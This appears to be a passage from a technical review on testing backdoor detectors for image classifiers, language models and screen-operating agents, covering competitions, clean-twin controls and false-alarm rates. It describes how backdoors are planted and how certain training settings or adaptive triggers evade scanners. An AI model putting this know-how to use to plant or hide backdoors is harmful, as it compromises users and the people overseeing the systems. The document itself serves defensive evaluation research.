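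Mirzaei and colleagues tested scanners on models for five image datasets, with eight types of attack. In an "all-to-one" backdoor, the model assigns every triggered image to a single target class, while in an "all-to-all" backdoor the wrong answer depends on the image's original class. They also included networks that the attacker had trained on adversarial examples to make them resist small perturbations (adversarial training). The table gives average accuracy in percent. MM-BD, UMD and FreeEagle are newer scanners than Neural Cleanse.

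| Scanner | All-to-one, ordinary training | All-to-one, adversarial training | All-to-all, ordinary training | All-to-all, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0 | 49.4 | 23.1 | 17.7 |
| MM-BD | 79.3 | 62.1 | 48.7 | 37.2 |
| UMD | 75.4 | 58.0 | 76.1 | 57.7 |
| FreeEagle | 76.3 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| TRODO-Zero | 79.4 | 77.0 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| TRODO | 90.7 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 86.1 |

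MM-BD and UMD scored 17 percentage points lower on all-to-one backdoors when models were adversarially trained, while TRODO scored only about three points lower. Mirzaei and colleagues explain that adversarially trained networks resist small changes to familiar images but remain vulnerable on unfamiliar ones, so TRODO can still detect the signal it uses. The effect on false alarms is less clear. IARPA introduced adversarial training in the third TrojAI round to suppress natural triggers, and Liu and colleagues saw a lower false positive rate in that round for a given trigger size. Adversarial training may therefore remove natural shortcuts but also make planted ones harder for most scanners to find.

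Accuracy combines false alarms and missed backdoors, but it still limits how common each can be. Half the models in each set were clean, so Neural Cleanse's 23.1% accuracy on all-to-all backdoors means it flagged at least 54% of the clean models, even if it missed every backdoored one. TRODO's 90.7% accuracy is compatible with a false positive rate from zero to 19%.

TRODO's lead was smaller on TrojAI models. It was the most accurate scanner in rounds 2, 4 and 11, though its accuracy in round 11 was only 61.3%. K-Arm, a faster form of trigger inversion, did better in rounds 0, 1 and 3.

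TRODO's signal is not specific to backdoors. The method ignores which class a perturbed image ends up in, and a clean network that easily becomes overconfident about unfamiliar images could produce the same gain in confidence. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that sensitivity to perturbations grows with the share of poisoned data and the size of the trigger, but only for linear models and an approximation of two-layer networks. The proof also doesn't rule out other causes of sensitivity.

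Accuracy also depends on the choice of OOD images. For CIFAR-10 networks, it was 96.8% with images from STL-10, a similar photograph collection, and 78.7% with pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Raising the confidence target from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 81%, and 0.5 was the best of seven values for four of the five datasets. A defender who cannot test these settings on known backdoors may get worse results.

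### When a working trigger is not the planted one

Even on a backdoored model, a scanner may find a trigger that the attacker never used. One face recogniser in the Neural Cleanse tests had been backdoored with a square trigger of 3,481 pixels. The scanner found an equally effective pattern of about 311 pixels in a different place. The neurons that Wang and colleagues identified as most relevant to the backdoor had an average activation of 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the pattern found and 17.1 with the original trigger. This suggests that the pattern partly activated the backdoor. However, they chose those neurons because they respond differently to clean and triggered images, and some may simply respond to the target class.

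The Trojan Detection Challenge at the NeurIPS 2023 conference measured this gap in language models. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 harmful strings, such as a dangerous shell command, and planted ten innocent-looking sentences as triggers for each. Participants received all 100 strings, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights before and after the fine-tuning (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*). They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

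The competition used two scores, both from 0 to 1. One measured how closely the model's output matched the target string when given a submitted trigger. The other, recall, compared the submitted triggers with the planted ones:

recall = average over planted triggers y of the highest BLEU(x, y) among submitted triggers x,

where BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

Most successful teams used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a counterpart of PGD for text. GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each token in a prompt, tries a random selection of them and keeps the best. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team scored 0.987 for producing the target strings and 0.167 for recall. Randomly chosen sentences of a similar kind would score 0.14 to 0.17 for recall. The winning team's strings could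 make the model produce almost any target, but resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) revisits the competition and again reports low recall, with the best value again about 0.17. It suggests that larger models may have even more room to encode triggers that look like normal behaviour, but does not test this.

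More searching might not have helped, because the planted triggers were often not the best strings. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from known planted triggers in the smaller of the two competition models. Only 33% of these triggers were local optima, meaning GCG could find no better string nearby, and only 5.5% were in the practice model. An optimiser that reaches a planted trigger will therefore usually move away from it.

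The winning team's score mainly shows that a strong optimiser can force a chosen output, even though it is almost perfect if every working string counts as a recovered trigger. Measuring how much the backdoor contributed would require running the same search on the original Pythia model. If the optimiser can make that model produce the same shell command in a similar time, finding a string that triggers the command is not evidence of tampering.

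Requiring a match with the planted text has the opposite problem, because a different string may still activate the planted mechanism. An experiment by Straznickas and colleagues provides some evidence of this. Their search for a trigger for one target was much faster when it started from a planted trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes taking only one to three steps. The planted triggers may be connected inside the model in a way that the search can exploit. Some of the strings may therefore have used the backdoor even if recall is low.

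The competition also didn't test whether participants could tell if a model had a backdoor. Straznickas and colleagues think detecting a backdoor is probably much easier than finding its exact trigger. But participants knew which outputs to look for. Someone scanning a real model would have to guess them, and could find strings that produce many outputs no attacker had planted.

One response is to check each string before raising an alarm. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add what they call a critical verification stage. It uses reworded prompts with the same meaning and special perturbations to separate real triggers from other adversarial strings. The stage likely relies on the fact that a planted trigger works in many contexts, while an optimised string may depend on the exact wording around it. A universal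 adversarial string would still be hard to exclude this way.

### The effect of training settings

How well scanners work also depends on how the attacker trained the model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) first tested three scanners on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored. Two of the scanners, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. The third is a meta-classifier that learns from the weights of example models.

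| Scanner | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 4% | 81% |
| DBS | 17% | 69% |
| Meta-classifier | 0% | 69% |

Yan and colleagues then planted backdoors with three levels of training intensity. Moderate training used typical settings and stopped once the trigger worked on 70% of inputs. Conservative training used fewer poisoned examples and a lower learning rate. Aggressive training used a higher learning rate and continued for 200 passes through the data. Both conservative and aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and scanner. In one case, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

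Conservative and aggressive training can defeat trigger inversion in different ways. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the classification loss at the planted trigger was about 5.0 after conservative training, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a scanner that found the trigger would probably reject it as too weak. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, and nearby strings gave the search almost no gradient to follow.

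These experiments used only backdoored models, so a scanner that flagged every model would have scored 100%. They show which backdoors go undetected, but not how many false positives would result from catching them. A scanner could accept weaker triggers to catch conservatively trained backdoors, but it would then probably accept more natural triggers in clean models too.

The meta-classifier failed for a different reason. Aggressive training changed the weights so much that the models no longer resembled the backdoored examples it was trained on. This is also distribution shift, but in models rather than images, and it can affect clean models too. IARPA's programme had the same problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls false positives "a persistent challenge" and describes many detectors as extremely sensitive to learning rates, the number of training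 passes and model accuracy. A scanner calibrated on models trained with one set of settings may therefore flag a clean model because its owner used others.

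## Test designs that tell the explanations apart

Most ambiguous results on backdoor detectors come from tests that lack one of two comparisons. Some tests leave out inputs that resemble triggered ones but do not activate the backdoor, and others do not run the same inputs through a network without a backdoor. A tester can include both comparisons, and each rules out explanations that the other does not.

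### A group of inputs for each rival explanation

The usual test contains only clean and triggered images. The table lists seven groups to add, with examples for the CIFAR-10 network whose trigger is a blended cartoon and whose target class is "airplane".

| Group | Example | Rival explanation: the detector responds to | Result to expect if it detects active backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted clean images | A frog at night | Any difference from the calibration data | Few alarms |
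| OOD images | A house number | Unfamiliar content | Few alarms |
| Random noise of the trigger's size | The cartoon's pixel changes in shuffled order | The amount of change to the pixels | Few alarms |
| A trigger the network never saw in training | Another cartoon, blended just as strongly | The look of an overlaid picture | Few alarms |
| Triggered images on which the backdoor fails | A frog with the cartoon, still classified as a frog | The presence of the trigger | Lower scores than when the backdoor works |
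| Adversarial images aimed at other classes | A frog perturbed towards "horse" | Any adversarial perturbation | Few alarms |
| Adversarial images aimed at the target class | A frog perturbed towards "airplane" | Any change that produces the target class | Scores that rise with use of the backdoor |

No single group of test inputs is enough to tell the explanations apart. The program that flags images with a white square in the corner does not flag night scenes, house numbers, noise, images with other triggers or adversarial images. Only the triggered images on which the backdoor fails reveal its flaw, because it flags them as readily as those on which the backdoor succeeds. The program that flags every image the network classifies as an airplane passes that check but wrongly flags adversarial images aimed at "airplane". It also flags genuine airplanes, so a tester should report results for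 clean images of the target class separately.

To make the noise, a tester can subtract the clean image from its triggered version, shuffle the differences among the pixels and add them back to the clean image. This removes the cartoon but keeps the size of the change almost exactly the same. Shuffling also turns the cartoon's smooth areas into grain, so a detector that responds to smooth overlays may not respond to the noise. The tester can use the other cartoon to check for this kind of detector.

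The untrained trigger must not resemble the real one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a language model. Its detector tries 21 prefixes on an adapter and looks for changes in behaviour. Removing the real trigger from the list did not weaken the detector, because five of the remaining prefixes were similar enough to reveal the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests another detector on eight backdoored language models. The trigger outscored its near neighbours in every model, but some neighbours also scored very high. An alarm on a near neighbour may therefore be correct. A tester should choose a very different pattern and use Chen and colleagues' wrong-key measurement to confirm from the network's answers that it does not activate the backdoor.

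Triggered images on which the backdoor fails are more informative when they score low than when they score high. If they score as low as clean images, the detector is clearly not responding to the cartoon's pixels alone. If they score high, the trigger may have partly activated the backdoor without changing the predicted class. These images are also not a random sample, since they may contain unusually strong evidence of their true class.

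For the adversarial groups, the tester should use more than one attack algorithm and separate attacks that changed the prediction from attacks that failed. The tester should also report images aimed at the target class in a separate row, with a measure of how much each one uses the backdoor.

### The clean twin

A clean twin is a network trained the same way as the backdoored one but without the backdoor. In the running example, the tester restores the original versions and correct labels of the 500 poisoned images, then repeats the training. A frog image with the cartoon has the same unusual pixels whichever network receives it, but only the backdoored network contains the planted mechanism.

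*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) used such twins to measure how much accuracy a network loses when a defence tries to remove a backdoor. Its results show how closely the twins' training has to match that of the backdoored networks. In BackdoorBench, networks with WaNet, BPP and input-aware backdoors train for 100 passes through the data, but their schedule does not lower the learning rate until pass 100, so the reduction never happens. Clean twins reached 91.5% accuracy on the WaNet schedule and 94.2% on the benchmark's usual schedule. Comparing a WaNet network with a clean one trained on the usual schedule would therefore mix the effect of the backdoor with that of unfinished training.

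The twin must also be free of the backdoor. BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so Xu and colleagues poisoned at most ten images and kept a twin only if the trigger worked on less than 5% of test images. For the blended trigger, one poisoned image was acceptable but ten were too many. With ten, the trigger worked on 11% to 16% of test images, compared with 2% to 3% in networks trained without it.

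Giving the twin the same random seed fixes the order of the data, but the two networks still turn out differently. Xu and colleagues found that pairing networks by seed did not make their estimates more precise. An independently trained clean network with the same settings gives the right answer on average, so a tester can use several of these instead of a same-seed twin. One is enough only for methods whose results vary little between runs.

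Twins are also useful for testing scanners. Across seven attacks, Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor in 16 of the 50 twins that Xu and colleagues trained, a false positive rate of 32% on networks trained in nearly the same way as the backdoored ones.

An ordinary twin is an imperfect control because it was trained without the cartoon. The backdoored network was trained on 500 images containing it, so the two differ in familiarity with the trigger as well as in the backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) used a stricter control. The researchers planted five backdoors in a language model with four billion parameters, and for each one they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In the running example, the equivalent control would be trained on the same 500 images, with the cartoon still in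 them but with correct labels. TrojAI includes similar clean models.

The stricter control overturned two apparent detections. One method looked for triggers by ranking every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it matched what the model had learned to read during fine-tuning. It ranked some triggers first or second, but they ranked just as high in the control, where they had no effect. The method had found something the model learned to recognise, which need not be a backdoor. The other apparent detection involved a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. When Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the backdoored model with the original, words associated with refusing appeared in the results, but the control showed that these words were not evidence of the backdoor.

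Training clean and backdoored models with the same settings isolates the effect of the backdoor, but it does not show how often a user would see false positives. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a scanner that had no false positives on clean models trained with one set of settings. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the learning rate scored 5% and 6% above its threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false positives. A tester therefore needs clean models with matched settings to find out what the detector responds to, and clean models with varied settings to estimate its false positive rate.

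### The difference in differences

With a twin, the tester can calculate how much of a detector's response depends on the poisoning. Let s_B be the detector's score on the backdoored network and s_C its score on the clean twin, after fitting the detector to each network separately. For a clean image x and its triggered version x′, the difference in differences is

D = [s_B(x′) − s_B(x)] − [s_C(x′) − s_C(x)].

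The usual test measures only the rise in score on the backdoored network. The formula subtracts the rise that the same trigger causes on a network without the backdoor. Here are invented average scores for two detectors:

| | Backdoored: clean | Backdoored: triggered | Rise | Twin: clean | Twin: triggered | Rise | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 12 | 40 | 28 | 11 | 31 | 20 | 8 |
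| Detector B | 12 | 40 | 28 | 11 | 13 | 2 | 26 |

The two detectors look identical on the backdoored network, but 20 of detector A's 28 points also appear on the twin, so A responds mostly to the cartoon's pixels. Detector B barely responds to the cartoon unless the network has learned to treat it as a trigger.

The calculation depends on the networks differing only in the poison, the tester applying the method in the same way to both, and the trigger doing nothing on the twin. Xu and colleagues set similar conditions for their accuracy measurements. They also found that a gap between the two networks before any defence could make the difference positive or negative. A tester should therefore report all four averages along with D.

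Scores may also have different scales on the two networks. Comparing alarm rates avoids this problem. Suppose the tester sets each network's threshold to flag 1% of clean images, and the detector then flags 95% of triggered images on the backdoored network and 60% on the twin. The difference in differences is (95 − 1) − (60 − 1) = 35 percentage points.

A large D shows that the detector responds to something the poisoning caused, but that may not be the planted mechanism. The program that flags every predicted airplane would also get a large D, because it flags nearly all triggered frogs on the backdoored network and hardly any on the twin, which mostly still classifies them as frogs. Only the groups that share the target class can show that the program is not detecting the mechanism.

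Adversarial examples are harder to compare in this way. Both networks can be shown the same cartoon, but PGD optimises each perturbation against the weights of one network. A frog image perturbed to fool the backdoored network may not fool the twin. The twin's score might then be low because the attack failed, not because the twin lacks the backdoor.

The tester could instead run PGD separately on each network, with the same budget and target class, and compare only the images on which the attack succeeds. The pixels then differ between the networks, and the confidence of their wrong answers may differ too. If the score still rises much more on the backdoored network, that suggests its perturbations use something the twin lacks. Repeating the comparison with "automobile" as the target would show whether the gap is specific to the backdoor's class.

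A tester can also optimise one perturbation against both networks at once, so that both classify the same image as an airplane. Such an image does not need the backdoor, because it also works on the twin, which has none. It may still activate the backdoor a little on the other network, but it comes closer to a certain negative than anything else in the target class. However, the search favours perturbations that avoid the backdoor, so their alarm rate is weak evidence about the rate for ordinary PGD images.

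### False positive rates by group, at a fixed threshold

Reporting a separate AUROC for each group keeps one group's results from masking another's, but it does not show how many alarms a defender would get.

Wen and colleagues tested their detector for language-model services, which flags prompts when the large model accepts too few of the small draft model's words, on four kinds of text. The average acceptance rate for triggered prompts was far below the clean rate on all four, so the signal was still present when the subject changed. But clean rates were high and consistent for structured tasks, and lower and more varied for summaries, where many continuations are plausible. The AUROC was 0.874 even for the hardest kind of text, yet a threshold set on one kind could still raise far too many false alarms on another.

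The tester should therefore fix the threshold on trusted inputs before looking at any other group. Some published results don't follow this rule. Keenan and colleagues used the best threshold for each case. Wang and colleagues chose DistScan's threshold to maximise accuracy on the models they were testing, though they also tried setting it from clean models alone.

A single false positive rate is not enough, as an invented example shows. A service receives 100,000 inputs, of which 10 are triggered and 1,000 are shifted, for example by fog. The tester has measured how often the detector flags each group at the chosen threshold.

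| Group | Inputs | Share flagged | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Ordinary | 98,990 | 0.1% | 99 |
| Shifted | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |

The detector raises about 509 alarms, of which 2% are real. Without the shifted inputs, 9% would be real. The overall false positive rate is only 0.5%, but the shifted inputs, which make up 1% of the traffic, cause about four-fifths of the alarms.

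A developer can also use the rates by group to decide what to fix. Removing every false alarm on ordinary inputs would raise the share of alarms that are real from 2% to only 2.4%, while cutting the false-alarm rate on shifted inputs from 40% to 4% would raise it to almost 7%. An operator can redo the calculation for a different mix of inputs. If fog affected 5% of inputs instead of 1%, only about one alarm in 200 would be real.

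Each group has to include enough images to estimate its alarm rate precisely. If a detector raises no alarms on 100 images, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 images with no alarms.

### Controls on agents that operate screens

The tests in *IDEA*, by Kou, Hou and colleagues, include several of these controls. They concern agents that receive an instruction and a screenshot and decide where to click or what to type. Each such decision is a step. Kou and colleagues planted five backdoors in an agent with three billion parameters:

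- an icon in a fixed corner makes it click a fixed point;
- a banner makes it click the banner;
- an icon in a random place makes it click the icon;
- an icon makes it type the attacker's text;
- a faint pattern over the whole screen redirects it.

The detector is based on the expectation that the instruction determines the agent's action on a clean step, while some part of the screen determines it on a triggered step. The detector replaces the instruction with up to four others that name different items on the screen, and measures how far the agent's internal state typically moves. It also blurs up to four regions of the screen, one at a time, and records the largest movement. If a backdoor is active, changing the instruction should move the state less than usual, or blurring a region should move it more.

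Both movements tend to be larger on unusual clean screens, so a fixed limit would confuse an odd screen with a trigger. Kou and colleagues correct for this by fitting two lines to clean steps:

log(E + c) = a₁ + b₁·log(n + c) + σ₁·u

log(S + c) = a₂ + b₂·log(n + c) − σ₂·v

E is the largest movement from blurring, S the movement from changing the instruction, n the step's distance from the average clean step and c a small constant. The constants σ₁ and σ₂ measure the normal scatter around each line. For a new step, u is how far the effect of blurring lies above that of equally unusual clean steps, and v is how far the effect of the instruction lies below it. The score is

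√(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²).

One triggered step had u = 1.35 and v = 3.63, which gives a score of 3.87. The detector raises an alarm only if the score passes a threshold and the step is among the roughly 5% most unusual by Mahalanobis distance.

At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 90% to 100% of the successful triggered steps for each backdoor and flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of clean steps. Mahalanobis distance alone did about as well on four of the backdoors, but it caught only 53% of steps with the randomly placed icon, while the full detector caught 96%.

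For that backdoor, Kou and colleagues also sorted steps into five ranges of unusualness and compared clean with triggered steps inside each range.

| Range | Mahalanobis: clean flagged | Mahalanobis: triggered flagged | Full detector: clean flagged | Full detector: triggered flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second lowest | 0.4% | 4% | 3% | 84% |
| Highest | 91% | 84% | 15% | over 99% |

Mahalanobis distance cannot separate clean steps from equally unusual triggered ones, so it flags both at similar rates. The full detector can separate them, but the rate at which it flags the most unusual clean steps is uncertain because the highest range contained only 33 of them, even after 20 repeated splits of the data.

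The next table gives the results when a clean agent saw a trigger, and when a backdoored agent saw a trigger from another backdoor.

| Agent | Trigger on screen | Agent obeyed it | Steps flagged | Clean steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Typed-text icon | 0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Clean | Randomly placed icon | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Clean | Full-screen pattern | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Full-screen backdoor | Corner icon | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
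| Typed-text backdoor | Randomly placed icon | 0.6% | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Random-icon backdoor | Typed-text icon | 89.9% | 89.6% | 0.8% |

In the last row, the supposedly foreign trigger activated the agent's own backdoor because both backdoors used the same icon, so the result is not a failure. Checking the network's answers catches this kind of mistake. In the other rows, the alarm rate stayed near the clean rate, except for the typed-text agent.

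From these figures, the difference in differences in alarm rates is about (96 − 0.8) − (0.9 − 0.6) = 95 percentage points for the randomly placed icon and about 88 for the full-screen pattern. The trigger's appearance therefore explains almost none of the detector's success, but the changed action could still explain much of it. A clean agent may also obey a misleading pop-up, and the detector would probably flag that step because it checks what controls the action, not how the agent came to behave that way. Kou and colleagues did not run a large-scale test with overlays that fool a clean agent, which would be the equivalent of adversarial images aimed at the target class.

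Triggered steps on which the attack failed were less informative. The detector flagged 94% of them when the trigger was the randomly placed icon and all of them when it was the typed text. But many were near misses, such as a click just outside the permitted distance from the target, so the backdoor had probably activated anyway.

An error in another experiment produced a better version of this control. When collecting data for an agent with a new full-screen trigger, Kou and colleagues forgot to resize the screenshots, and the backdoor did not work on any of 1,000 triggered steps. The detector flagged 7.3% of them, compared with about 1% of clean steps. After they fixed this, the backdoor worked on 989 steps and the detector flagged 97.5% of those. The trigger's appearance thus caused some alarms, but far fewer than the active backdoor did.

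They also tested six harmless changes on 500 clean steps for each of two agents: leaving out the resizing, adding noise, compressing the image heavily, inverting the colours, and adding a harmless icon or banner. The alarm rate was between 0.5% and 0.9%, compared with 0.8% to 0.9% without any change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the share of steps that counted as unusual stayed between 4% and 5% throughout, so none of the changes moved the agent's internal state in the way a trigger does. Even leaving out the resizing, which cut the agent's accuracy from 86% to about 53%, did not make more steps count as unusual. A shift that looks drastic to a person may not test a particular detector, so a tester should check that the shift changes what the detector measures.

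Kou and colleagues acknowledge another confound. The triggered steps came from recorded sessions that had supplied the agent's training data, though not from the exact steps used in training, while the clean steps came from other sessions. The detector could be responding to that difference. The low alarm rates in the control runs make this unlikely to explain the main result, provided those runs used the same kind of sessions. Testing the same screenshots with and without the trigger would remove this confound.

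They had also chosen the form of the score after seeing results for the five backdoors, so they froze it and tested it on two new agents. The score caught 97.5% of triggered steps on one and 88% on the other, with false positive rates just under 1%. A different simpler score did better on each agent, but no single alternative did well on both.

### Objections to these controls

No list of shifts is complete, so a detector that ignores fog, night scenes and cheap cameras may still flag snow. Passing the test supports a claim only about the listed groups, while failing it shows a real weakness. Comparing equally unusual inputs, as Kou and colleagues did, reduces the dependence on a list because nobody has to name why an input is unusual. This comparison still needs enough unusual clean inputs, and Kou and colleagues had 33 in their highest range. An operator can also add a sample of recent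 traffic as another group, although a few of those inputs might carry a trigger.

A more practical objection is that clean twins add training to experiments that can already take a lot of computing. Abad and colleagues needed over 170 days of computing for about 2,800 successful runs with their selection of defences. However, researchers who test a detector usually train the backdoored networks themselves, so one twin for each at most doubles the training. For fine-tuned language models, a twin requires only another round of fine-tuning. Researchers cannot build a twin for a released model whose training data and settings are secret, and a clean model from another developer would differ in too many ways to replace it. But defenders do not need a twin to use the detector on a released model, because twins are only for evaluating the method.

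Fixed groups of inputs also do not measure resistance to an attacker who knows the detector. To evade the detector for screen agents, such an attacker would need a trigger that controls the action while keeping both u and v at or below zero. Kou and colleagues did not test such an attack and do not claim resistance to it. Their full-screen backdoor came closest to one, because they trained the agent to keep following changed instructions even with the trigger present.

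Abad and colleagues make separate recommendations to test every defence against an attacker who knows it and to report how it behaves when there is no attack. A detector should have to pass both tests with the same settings, including the threshold used for the controls. Otherwise, a defender could lower the threshold to catch an evasive trigger and then flag most foggy images. An attacker might also exploit the false alarms directly, by using fog as the trigger or by sending so many harmless foggy images that the operator stops investigating them.
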